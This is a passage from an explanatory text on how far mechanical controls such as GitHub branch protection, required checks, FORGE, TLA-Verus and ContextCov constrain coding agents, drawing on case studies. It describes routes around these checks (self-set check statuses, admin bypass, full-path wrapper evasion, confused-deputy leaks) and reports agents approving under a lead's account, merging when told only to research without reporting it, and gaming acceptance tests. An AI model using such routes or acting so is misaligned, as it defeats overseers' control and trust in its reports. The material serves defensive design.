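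On GitHub, the agent first uploads its work to a separate branch and opens a pull request to merge that branch into main. The branch consists of commits, which are recorded revisions of the code, each with a unique identifier. Once an administrator requires reviews, collaborators can change main only through an approved pull request, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

The server then needs results from the required checks, which are automated runs that the administrator has made conditions for merging. In the billing service these might be the tests, Mypy and the SQL lint rule. Each must pass on the latest commit, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. By default the branch must also be up to date with main, so that the tests cover the export together with any changes colleagues have merged in the meantime.

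A required check can pass even if no test passed. GitHub accepts "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "success". When a job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it. If the administrator required only a final summary job, failing tests could cause GitHub to skip it, and the merge might go through. The team can prevent this by making the summary job run even when tests fail. Anyone with write access to the repository, including an agent, can also set the status of any check. An agent could therefore mark the tests as passed without running them, and the result would be a self-report that looks like a check. Administrators can prevent this by accepting the result only from one named application.

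The pull request also needs an approval from an account that has write access and isn't the author's. If someone assigned the work to GitHub's own agent, Copilot, that person can't approve the result either, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. A reviewer can click a button or send the approval through GitHub's programming interface. The server stores a record, shown here with invented values and fewer fields than in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*:

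```
account:       colleague
state:         APPROVED
commit:        7c41e9
submitted at:  2026-10-05 14:20:11
text:          (empty)
```

A reviewer who requests changes through this interface has to write an explanation, but one who approves can leave the text empty.

An agent may push another commit after a reviewer has approved its pull request. If the administrator has turned on dismissal of stale approvals, the server cancels the approval when the proposed changes differ from those the reviewer approved. A milder setting keeps old approvals but requires someone other than whoever pushed last to approve the latest push. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about someone adding unreviewed code to an approved pull request.

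A reviewer can also block the merge by requesting changes. If she becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the review. An administrator who gives an agent write access should therefore restrict who can dismiss reviews. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists this restriction as an option for rulesets, an alternative form of branch protection.

When a person or a program asks to merge, the server compares these records with the settings and either merges the change or returns an error.

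By default, a branch protection rule does not bind administrators or roles with a special bypass permission, though a team can extend it to them. A ruleset instead has a bypass list, which can include roles, teams and applications. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes an option that requires those on the list to open a pull request before they bypass the other rules, which leaves a record of their changes. An agent that works through an administrator's login gets the administrator's exemptions.

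The server's decision thus depends on accounts, revisions, results and times, none of which shows how carefully the reviewer read the code.

### Agents with a person's account

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is the technical lead there and works with two engineers. Claude Code sessions wrote and reviewed changes, submitted approvals and carried out merges, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own.

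The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to be able to show who had approved each change. Manji compared GitHub's records with the transcripts of agent sessions saved on Manji's own computer. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji associated 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker, and Manji inferred that they were associated with agents because they came from the lead's account. The team merged 342 of the 428 during the period covered by the transcripts, which showed that agent sessions had opened 330 of the 342.

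Branch protection on main required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a check named `test`. The team began working under this rule on 28 September, and both requirements were continuously in force from 3 October. From then until 16 October, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding those from a bot that updates software libraries. All 263 had a valid approval and a passing check, but for 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

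By the team's design, one agent session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed on the current revision, and submitted the approval through Manji's account. From 28 September on, that account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. About two-thirds of the approval commands ran a script that approved only if every check had passed. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried agent markers from the engineer's side, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, although GitHub's record showed two people.

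Manji personally decided on some of the approvals for the 71 merges and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents instructed to review the code adversarially. Manji kept no record of which were which, and the transcripts show only that an agent issued the command, not who decided that it should.

The other 192 merges relied on approvals from an engineer's account, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so could not check who had submitted them. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, the engineers rated their agreement 3 and 4 out of 5.

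Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed on the server. In two other cases, the same engineer approved a pull request on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. Requesting changes would have blocked both merges, but GitHub stored the reviews as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the condition being met.

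The 27 percent figure can't be taken as an estimate for other teams because it comes from one company with three engineers over two weeks. Manji also directed the agents, managed both survey respondents and wrote the paper with AI assistance. But the same problem can arise wherever agents act through people's accounts.

### The core gate property

Manji also checked whether branch protection had worked, by recomputing its two main conditions from GitHub's records. This does not assume that the server enforced them. Take a pull request with author *u* and final commit *h*, which someone merged at time *t*:

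```
approved = there is an approval of commit h,
           by an account other than u, submitted before t
checked  = of the runs of the required check on h that started before t,
           the latest one succeeded and finished before t

core gate property = approved and checked
```

An approval counts only if it is the reviewer's latest review before the merge and nobody has dismissed it.

Two merges on 14 October show how the property can fail or hold. Agents had split a user interface redesign into a stack of eight pull requests. The lowest, number 1337, targeted main, and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent then merged the upper seven, from the top down, with a single command that took 58 seconds.

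| | Pull request 1344 | Pull request 1337 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A working branch | Main |
| Approval of the merged commit | None; the approval named an earlier commit | 17:51:59 |
| Required check on the merged commit | Started at 17:27:29 | 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 |
| Merge | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| Core gate property | Fails | Holds |

Number 1344 was second from the top. When the agent merged 1345 into 1344's branch, the branch gained a new commit, so *h* changed. Nine seconds later the agent merged 1344. By then the engineer's approval was for an outdated commit, and the check on the new one hadn't started, so both conditions failed. The check later passed, but it started too late to prevent the merge.

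The final commit of pull request 1337 also changed, because it now contained the other seven. But the pull request targeted main, where branch protection applied, so GitHub dismissed the old approval. The engineer approved the new commit, and the check passed on it before the merge.

GitHub often dismissed an approval because a later commit had changed what the reviewer approved. From 28 September on, it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests. On 83 of the 84, somebody approved the final commit before the merge. Without dismissal, GitHub would have accepted approvals of earlier versions than the ones being merged.

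### Merges without the evidence

In the same period, 24 merges lacked the core gate property. They had three kinds of cause, which overlapped in some cases:

- Someone had switched enforcement off around an individual merge, usually under a recorded emergency procedure.
- A merge script had read a general status instead of the required check, and recorded four merges as passing when they had not. Enforcement was off at the time, so the server did not catch the error.
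- The change had gone into a branch that the rule didn't cover, as with 1344.

The last kind broke no company rule, since the team had chosen to protect only main and the production release branch, but it can still mislead someone who reads the history later. GitHub attributes the seven merges on 14 October to the technical lead, and six of them appear beside approvals of superseded commits.

Branch protection also covered only a small part of what the company wanted from its agents. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The gate introduced in September would not fully prevent a repeat, because an agent told not to merge can still merge an approved pull request.

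Between 21 September and 8 October, the company turned 45 corrections of this kind into standing rules, in files that later sessions read. A mechanism enforced 3 of the rules and partly enforced another 7, while the remaining 35 existed only as instructions. Manji classified the rules with a model's help and nobody repeated the classification, so the exact split is uncertain. Most of the rules still appear to have been advisory, even though the company was actively tightening its controls.

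### Controls that are optional

Branch protection does little until a team turns on the right settings. During Bashi AI's first ten weeks, when administrators could still merge without an approval, only 103 of 391 merges had the core gate property. The required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, so those without the property usually lacked an approval.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, found that such controls are mostly optional. They read the documentation of Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, along with GitHub's pages on its own controls and the terms of seven providers. They identified 18 mechanisms for checking an agent's work. For 15 of these, the product will not proceed without the check, but the vendors say that users can turn 13 of those 15 on or off, or get permission to bypass them.

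Required approvals apply only where someone has configured them. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. The block holds until a person retries the merge with manual approval. Claude Code has no such block outside auto mode.

One of the two exceptions is GitHub's rule that Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own pull request. But GitHub also describes a separate feature that lets a Copilot session merge a pull request when a user instructs it to, once the platform's other rules permit the merge. The other exception is a prompt in Devin's hosting feature that requires the user's approval before each deployment, though the hosting feature is off for enterprise organisations.

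Vendors documented the default setting for only 6 of the 15 mechanisms. Farrag and Saber inferred that the other nine are off by default or apply only in a mode the user has to select, mostly because the documentation tells readers how to enable them.

These counts depend partly on definitions, since four of the 15 mechanisms compel a check only in a particular mode, and excluding them leaves 11. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers what vendors document, not how many teams leave the controls off. A control with an off switch is still mechanical rather than advisory if only an administrator can use the switch and the agent can't act as an administrator.

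The vendors also differ on whether a person must do the check. One Cursor product assesses the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the risk is below a threshold the team has set. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions.

GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from satisfying the required-approvals rule, because a user could otherwise merge a change that no other user had reviewed. Approvals from GitHub Actions still counted by default, to avoid breaking existing projects. In September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot's reviews can also count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The billing company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the code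 that handles customer data.

A Copilot approval at least appears in the record as Copilot's. The approvals that agents submitted at Bashi AI appeared as the technical lead's.

### A second account and a second person

The fourth rule of the invoice example asks for "another person's approval". The server evaluates a slightly different rule:

```
rule the server evaluates:  a second account approved this revision
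rule the company means:     a second person judged this revision
```

At Bashi AI, the rule about accounts was machine-evaluable, and all 263 merges into main satisfied it. Nothing evaluated the rule about people, because the server had no input that could distinguish Manji's decision from an agent's. Enforcing the account rule more reliably would not have changed that.

An account's approval was never good evidence that someone had judged the change. It used to be reasonable evidence that the account's owner had approved it, as long as people didn't share their passwords. Coding agents weaken that evidence because they can write a change under one person's login and approve it under another's.

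Farrag and Saber searched the vendors' documentation for any record that a person had done the checking the terms of service require. They found only records of actions, such as a review or a merge. GitHub's audit log for organisations records that an account submitted a review, but has no field for whether the review was an approval or what the reviewer assessed.

### Proposed remedies

Manji recommends giving each agent role its own identity and letting only people hold the credentials that count for approval. Separate accounts alone would not be enough, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. One way is to require approval from a code owner, an account responsible for particular files, and to list only people as code owners. Agents could still review and comment, but their approvals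 would not satisfy the rule.

Alternatively, an administrator can use GitHub's rulesets to require a particular team's approval whenever a pull request changes certain files. The billing company could create a team that contains only people's accounts and require its approval for any change to the invoice export. Both arrangements fail if an agent can use one of those people's logins.

Another proposal is to record who made a decision, as well as which account acted. An agent might add a session identifier to each review and note that the technical lead had agreed, but a note the agent writes is a self-report, like the test evidence that agents filed for themselves in Gorinevski's project. Manji argues that a record of a decision carries weight only if it arrives through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an identity that no agent holds. The team should also state what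 an approval means. At Bashi AI, according to one engineer, it meant that the engineer had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, not necessarily that they had read every line.

The third remedy is to recompute the core gate property on a schedule and report the results for each branch. This takes few resources: checking 786 pull requests took around a thousand read-only requests to GitHub. It would reveal merges made while enforcement was off, merges into unprotected branches, and scripts that misread a result. It would not reveal the problem with the 71 merges, because the property holds for all of them. The formula compares accounts, as the server does, so it can provide information about people only once agents have their own accounts.

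Most of this is still untested. Bashi AI had already changed its merge script to read the required check on the exact commit, and Manji ran the recomputation once, for the study. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to disclose the approvals the agents had submitted.

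## How far a control runs independently of the agent

In Manji's merge records, GitHub's server checked that merges into main had an approval, but agents had submitted many of the approvals. The check ran independently of the agents, while part of its evidence came from them. The claim that mechanical controls run independently of the agent therefore contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Six questions separate them:

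1. Who starts the check?
2. Who can change its rule?
3. Who supplies what it reads?
4. Whose credentials does it respect, and can the agent use them?
5. Who reports its verdict?
6. Does every route pass through it?

Taken literally, "runs independently" covers only the first question. The working definition of a mechanical control also requires that the agent cannot change the rule and, as with Anderson's reference monitor, cannot bypass the check. The definition doesn't cover inputs, credentials or reporting.

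The table applies the questions to the four controls on the invoice export. In the weak arrangements, the agent uses the login of an engineer with administrator rights and can edit the settings of every check. In the strong ones, the agent has its own account, and an administrator keeps the settings where that account can't edit them.

| | Starts the check | Can change the rule | Supplies the input | Credentials it respects | Reports the verdict | Routes covered |
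|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Egress proxy, weak:** programs choose whether to use it | The agent's programs | Agent | The agent's program names the host | Engineer's, shared with the agent | Agent | Only traffic sent to the proxy |
| **Egress proxy, strong:** the network has no other exit | The network | Administrator | The agent's program names the host | Administrator's | Proxy log | All traffic from the sandbox |
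| **Type check, weak:** the agent runs Mypy | Agent | Agent | Agent writes the code and its types | Engineer's, shared with the agent | Agent | Code can reach main unchecked |
| **Type check, strong:** the server runs Mypy | Server | Administrator | Agent writes the code and most types; the company owns `Money` | Administrator's | Server | All merges into main |
| **Lint rule, weak:** the agent runs the linter | Agent | Agent | Agent writes the code and any suppressions | Engineer's, shared with the agent | Agent | Code can reach main unchecked |
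| **Lint rule, strong:** the server runs it and ignores suppressions | Server | Administrator | Agent writes the code | Administrator's | Server | All merges into main |
| **Branch protection, weak:** administrators are exempt | Server | Agent | Agent can submit approvals and test results | Any account with write access | Server | Administrators can merge without it |
| **Branch protection, strong:** only people can approve, and one application posts test results | Server | Administrator | Reviewers approve; the agent may have written the tests | Reviewers', which the agent lacks | Server | All merges into main |

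The strong arrangements change most of the answers, but they change the input column least, because the agent still names the host, writes the code and often writes the tests.

The SQL lint rule needs the agent's code as its input, because that code is what will run. A check becomes less independent when the agent also supplies evidence about the code, such as a test or an approval, because the result then partly depends on whether the agent is right about its own work.

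### When the agent wrote the tests

Suppose the server runs the invoice tests before every merge, using settings the agent can't change. The agent can't skip the tests or misreport their result. But if the agent also wrote the tests, a pass is still partly the agent's own claim that the export is correct.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how this happens. Let *S* be the specification and *Ŝ* the agent's reading of it. The agent derives both the program *P* and the tests *T* from its reading:

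*S* → *Ŝ* → *P*
*S* → *Ŝ* → *T*

A pass shows that *P* agrees with *T*. If the agent misread the specification, both can be wrong in the same way, as with the export that covered the last thirty days instead of the previous month.

Even an agent that reads the specification correctly tests only the cases it thought of. A later change can break the untested cases without any test failing. A pass still shows that the code runs on the server and behaves as the tests describe, which the agent's statement alone that the tests passed doesn't establish.

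Tests written by agents need not be poor. A common measure of test quality is the mutation score, the share of deliberately broken versions of a program that its tests catch. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.752 for Claude, 0.647 for Cursor and 0.546 for Codex, compared with 0.566 for tests written by people. On average, the agents scored 0.083 higher than people (95 percent confidence interval 0.029 to 0.137).

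But mutation scoring uses the existing program as the standard of correctness. Tests for the thirty-day export would score higher if they caught a version that used thirty-one days, although both versions are wrong. A high score therefore can't rule out a misreading that the code and the tests share.

Agents also tend not to examine their earlier mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each extending one software feature over 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never saw the results. After a failed stage, agents didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed. Their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

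### Hidden and separately owned tests

Having someone other than the agent write the tests brings in a second reading of the task. The company can also hide the tests from the agent, which prevents it from fitting its code to the particular test cases.

*Building to the Test* (2026) shows why hiding tests from an agent can matter. Agents that could use the acceptance tests while they worked passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the requested library unused or missing. Without the tests, the agents built too little of the library. Hiding tests makes a pass better evidence, but it also removes guidance.

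As a compromise, Sion and April suggest keeping the tests hidden and, when one fails, giving the agent only the input, the observed result and the requirement it broke. For the invoice export, the agent might learn that the file produced on 1 March 2027 contained invoices from 30 January. It could then correct the dates without seeing which other months the tests cover.

They also planted 46 faults in three services to compare the builder's own tests with those of a verifier, a second agent that started in a fresh context. The verifier's tests caught more faults (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Using a verifier from a different AI provider did not improve detection further. The verifier's tests occasionally expected the wrong result.

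The builder's programs were correct before Sion and April planted the faults, so the comparison supports the worry about incomplete tests more directly than the worry about shared misreadings. It also suggests that a team can benefit from having a fresh session of the same model write the tests. But the two sessions have the same training, so they could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

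Sion and April add a condition that the six questions leave out. They want the verifier's objective to be separate from the builder's success, because a verifier rewarded when the pipeline passes has the same incentive as the builder. This condition matters little for a type checker, which applies fixed rules, but a lot for any person or agent who writes tests.

Separate tests can also be wrong. Dhuri's hidden tests, for example, were arguably wrong about the idempotency key. The billing company could reduce that risk by asking the accountants for the correct files for a few past months. If an administrator stores those files where the agent can't read or change them, a pass shows that the export matches the accountants' files for those months.

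### FORGE's push gate

An agent can start part of a check without weakening it, as long as something else blocks further progress until the check has passed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, called FORGE. It sits between an agent and its tools, records messages, tool calls and results, and evaluates rules written in the logic language Datalog before allowing an action.

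In one case study, FORGE controls when a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor can push, meaning upload its commits to a shared server. The gate requires that a search for leaked passwords and a scan for security weaknesses both follow every edit and pass. Edits to the project's list of outside packages need a third scan. For each kind of scan, the rule is roughly:

push allowed only if, for every relevant edit *e*, there is a passing scan *s* with *e* ≺ *s* ≺ push

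Here *a* ≺ *b* means that *a* happened before *b* and could have influenced it. A scan from before the latest edit doesn't count.

Palumbo and colleagues describe an agent that added a search function and built its SQL query from the user's input. The unit tests passed because none of them checked for SQL injection. When the agent tried to push, FORGE blocked the push and reported the missing scan. The agent ran the scan, which failed, and rewrote the query. The new code passed the required scans, and the agent pushed it. The agent chose when to scan, but it could not push without a passing scan.

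This only works if FORGE's records are accurate, and the gate relies on several of them:

- **The edits.** FORGE has to recognise every tool that can change a file. If an edit goes unrecorded, the rule does not require a scan for it.
- **The push.** The rule identifies a push from the text of the command, so someone has to list the forms a push can take in each product.
- **The scan results.** The rule looks for the word "PASS" in the scanner's recorded output. The agent's own summary has no effect, but a scanner that misses a weakness will still let it through.
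- **The order of events.** The records show that a scan followed an edit and could have depended on it. They don't by themselves show that the scanner read the edited file.

FORGE's monitor may record a dependency between two events that had no real connection, and in the last item this could make the push gate more permissive, because the gate counts a link from an edit to a scan in favour of the push. FORGE's design assumes the opposite effect. Palumbo and colleagues call these spurious dependencies conservative because they can lead to more blocking, which is true of a rule that stops an agent from emailing secret data.

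Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are true. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that bypass the monitored software. FORGE verifies credentials itself, so an agent can't just claim to be someone else, but this wouldn't help if the agent held the engineer's real credentials.

A scan on the code-hosting server would avoid some of these dependencies because it would read the uploaded commit itself and need no history of the edits. But by the time the scan ran, the code would already have left the developer's machine, perhaps with a password in it. A company could use both controls.

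### A gatekeeper with its own account

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent from the merge decision more thoroughly. Its system produces machine-checked proofs that designs for distributed software have certain properties. One agent, the prover, writes the proofs and another reviews them, but a set of scripts called the gatekeeper decides what to merge.

The three run under separate accounts on a Linux machine. The prover can request checks, a review or a merge, but only the gatekeeper can merge. The prover can run only eight fixed commands through the gatekeeper. A script owned by the machine's administrator account runs on the repository's server. It examines every upload and blocks updates to the main branch unless the commit meets the merge conditions.

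The gatekeeper also records each check, review and merge in a signed ledger. Every record contains a hash of the one before it, which exposes deletions. The prover can read the ledger but can't write to it or read the signing key, so no verdict reaches the ledger through the prover's own report.

The design also limits the problem of agent-written evidence. The prover writes the proof, but the gatekeeper compares its file with the original task and rejects any change to the statement it had to prove, as well as any new assumption that would make the proof trivial. The check for new assumptions is necessary because Verus, the program that verifies the proofs, lets the prover declare some facts without proving them, so it could report no errors even if the prover had assumed the answer.

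Anyone, including the agent, can write a proof, because the verifier checks it against a fixed statement. But an agent that writes a test also decides what counts as correct.

Part of the merge decision is still a judgement, because a language model reviewer must approve the change. The fixed statement can also be weaker than it appears. In one run, the prover had to show that a group of computers never elects two leaders in the same term. It succeeded, but only because the design, as written, never let any computer in a group of two or more stand for election. The gatekeeper, though independent, could not check whether this was the intended design.

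### When a tool has the agent's permissions

A separate account matters because a program normally has the permissions of whoever starts it. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, encountered this problem while using Claude Code on a fluid flow simulator. Some of its source files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read those files to build the simulator, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

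The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account. The container around the agent can restrict accounts and folders. The harness's permission rules match the text of a command or a file's path, and its sandbox matches paths. None of the three can restrict access to a file based on which program is reading it.

Either way of writing the rule fails. If the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, it can't read the protected files and the build stops. If the rule makes an exception for the compiler, the agent can run the compiler and may see the protected files' contents in its output. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program does something for an untrusted one that the untrusted one isn't allowed to do itself.

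Roy classified fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent. Both the permission rules and the sandbox covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. Roy saw two routes refused in practice and classified the other thirteen from documentation and reasoning without trying them, so the counts describe gaps in coverage, not how often an attack would succeed.

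Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks, but this did not fix the problem, because each rule still named a command and a target, not the program that would receive the data. A proper solution, Roy argues, would check each file as a program opens it, limit what the compiler returns, and give the compiler a permission that the agent can't acquire by starting the compiler. Roy found no existing system that provides such a permission.

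An ordinary user can get closer to an independent control with a broker, a second account that holds the protected files and the build instructions. The agent submits its code to the broker and receives a filtered reply. This resembles the gatekeeper in TLA-Verus, but here a useful error message may leak a protected line. Replying only "failed" avoids that but gives the agent little help in correcting its code.

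The invoice job has a simpler version of the same problem. If the tests need a password for the billing database and the agent runs them under its own account, the company should assume the agent can obtain the password. Running the tests on the server under another account would prevent that access, although the test output might still contain customer data.

### Ten rounds of repair

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a control that failed on several of the six questions in turn. Claude wrote much of the code for Meiklejohn's live music app. Each pull request had to include a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to evidence such as passing tests. A check on the server rejected pull requests without a valid permit.

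The server check worked, but agents kept submitting changes with missing or broken permits. Meiklejohn first added firmer wording to the rules file, but this did not change the agents' behaviour. The next remedy, a script that checked the permit before each upload, ran only where someone had installed it, and agents had little reason to install it. An early version of the script checked the files in the working folder instead of the version about to be uploaded, so a permit could pass locally and then fail on the server.

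A later version updated the evidence file at every upload and then refused to continue because a file had changed, so for a time nobody could upload anything. Meiklejohn counts ten rounds of building and repair. Claude sessions wrote most of the fixes and Meiklejohn approved them, so the agents helped write the control meant to constrain them.

After the permits were finally in order, the app went blank during a concert. One change had broken a component used on nearly every page. Its tests had passed because they checked the page while it was still loading, before the error occurred. The permit check had confirmed that the agents supplied evidence, but the evidence didn't show that the pages worked. Meiklejohn later added a test that fails when a page produces an uncaught error.

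Meiklejohn reversed three releases directly through the hosting provider because a correction through the permit check would have taken too long to restore the service. A route around a control isn't always a defect, but only people can hold the credentials for it if the control is to bind the agent.

This is one developer's account of one project, with no count of how many changes followed the rules without trouble, so it can't show how often such controls fail. But it does show that a team can solve the problem of who starts a check and still have a problem with what the check reads.

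### What "independent" can mean

The answers to the six questions determine how far each arrangement can accurately be called "independent of the agent." The table runs roughly from the weakest claim of independence to the strongest, assuming the checking software works correctly.

| Arrangement | What is independent of the agent | What a pass allows one to say |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the type checker, linter or tests and reports the result | Nothing that the engineer can rely on | The agent says that the code passed |
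| An optional hook or proxy | The check, on the occasions when it runs | The actions that reached the check passed; others may have avoided it |
| Branch protection with shared logins | The server's comparison of its records | A second account approved the change, and an agent may have been using it |
| The server runs the agent's tests from locked settings | Execution, settings and verdict | The agent's code agrees with the agent's tests |
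| FORGE's push gate | The decision to allow a push, and the scanner's verdict | A passing scan followed every edit that FORGE recorded |
| The server runs the type checker from locked settings | Execution, rule and verdict | The code passes the checker's rules for its declared types, many of which the agent chose |
| An egress proxy that is the only way out | Execution, rule, log and coverage of the sandbox | Sandboxed programs connected only under host names on the list |
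| The server runs the lint rule from locked settings and ignores suppressions | Execution, rule and verdict; the code is itself the thing under test | The merged code contains no match for the company's pattern |
| The server runs hidden tests that someone else owns | Execution, verdict and the choice of expected results | The code agrees with another reading of the task in the cases tested |
| The TLA-Verus gatekeeper | Execution, rule, verdict and the statement to prove | The proof establishes the stated property, and a second agent accepted it |
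| Branch protection with approval credentials that only people hold | Execution, rule, verdict and approval | A person approved this version, with whatever care that person took |

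## Turning written rules into enforced checks, and what enforcement costs

The invoice example has five short rules, and four of them suit a familiar kind of check. Real rules files are longer and vaguer. Someone has to turn a written rule into a program before anyone can ask how independently the check runs.

### How many written rules a program could check

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 rules files from 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements. About a third of the statements only describe the project, for example by naming its web framework. The other 1,361 tell the agent to do or avoid something. The table sorts these rules by what a program would have to observe to check them.

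| What a program would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can observe, because the rule concerns reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before a change |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| A single action | 29% | Never push directly to main |
| Several actions, with their order or the data that passes between them | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

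Software can therefore observe something relevant to 83 percent of the rules. Only 26.4 percent of those rules, or about 22 percent of all the rules, name every command, path and pattern they refer to, so that someone could write a check from the text alone. Most of the others depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs "all the tests". The rest depend on the current task, like a ban on updating libraries without approval. Rules about several actions are the hardest to turn into checks, and 95 percent of them need facts about the project or task.

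These percentages are approximate. A language model labelled the statements, people reviewed a sample of 100, and the projects studied are skewed towards recent ones that build AI agents.

Even a clear rule may lack a suitable enforcement point. A hook on the agent's tool calls misses a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. An operating-system sandbox covers the script too, but it controls access to files and networks, not the order of events. ActPlane is an attempt to fill this gap from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. In its rule language, "run the tests before committing" might look like this for the billing service:

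```
kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

As with FORGE's push gate, a successful test run has to follow the latest edit. Otherwise the kernel blocks the commit, even if a script started it. This check doesn't capture all of the written rule, because a successful run of one small test file would apparently satisfy it.

A coding agent translated all 607 rules about actions into this language in 34 minutes, at about three cents a rule. Every translation compiled, but two-thirds of the resulting clauses only notify the agent and let the action proceed, so under the working definition they are warnings, not mechanical controls. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for rules loaded before the agent starts, which it cannot weaken, and not for rules it adds for itself while working.

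A test of 38 of the translated rules used 190 recorded pieces of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. The translated rules detected 77.2 percent of the violations. They also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant cases, 17 times because the rule was too broad. After the translator saw the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7 percent. That figure comes from the same cases, so it may not hold for new ones.

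### Translating the `Money` rule

A type checker only partly enforces the rule "Use the `Money` type for amounts." It rejects a plain number where a function requires `Money`, but it doesn't make the agent declare `Money`. The agent can write a new function that takes `total: float`, call it with a `float`, and get no type error.

The engineer therefore needs a second check, on the declarations. She first has to settle what an amount is. A person would say that it is a sum somebody owes or has paid, which excludes a tax rate or a number of invoices. A program can't read that from a `float`, so she falls back on names:

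```
for every field and parameter in the billing code:
    if its name contains "amount", "price" or "total",
    its declared type must be Money
```

Four declarations from possible versions of the export show how well this works.

| Declaration | Result of the check | What the written rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| `total: float`, the sum due on an invoice | Rejected | `Money` |
| `late_fee: float` | Accepted | `Money` |
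| `total_pages: int` | Rejected | No change |
| `amount: Money`, with euros labelled as dollars | Accepted | The correct currency |

The program doesn't capture what "amount" means, which causes the errors in the second and third rows. It also omits the reason for the rule, which was to stop anyone from adding euros to dollars. Adding "fee" to the list and excepting "pages" would fix those two rows, but the program would still miss a parameter named `balance`.

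A better check might start from the database. The engineer could list the columns that hold money and require the code that reads them to return `Money`. This avoids guessing about names, but somebody has to update the list whenever the database changes, and the check misses amounts that the code calculates without reading a column. She would probably want both checks, and would still have to read the code that converts currencies.

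### From a rules file to running checks

*ContextCov* automates this kind of translation in six steps:

1. A parser turns the rules file into a tree, so that each rule keeps the headings above it. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" then applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense without its headings.
3. The model sorts the rule into one of four groups: commands, source code, the structure of the program, or design principles that require judgement.
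4. For the first three groups, a coding agent writes a check in Python, tries it on the repository and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms.
5. While the working agent does its task, a wrapper script stands in for each monitored command, such as `npm`, and runs the relevant check first. Other checks search the source code or a graph of which modules import which.
6. If a check fails, the agent receives an error that names the rule and the violation, and can try again.

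The wrappers work because the shell finds them before it finds the real programs. An agent that typed the full path to the real `npm` would bypass the check, so the wrappers fall short of external enforcement. *ContextCov* says its purpose is to restrain a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes, not a malicious one.

When a rule is unclear, the system applies a strict reading. The rule "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. This follows the same reasoning as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

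The experiment used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. GPT-5.2 attempted each task in three ways, the last two of which allowed up to five rounds of correction.

| What the agent received | Patches with no violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The rules file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The rules file and criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
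| The rules file and errors from ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

A task took 422 seconds on average with ContextCov and 328 seconds with the rules file alone.

### Who wrote the yardstick

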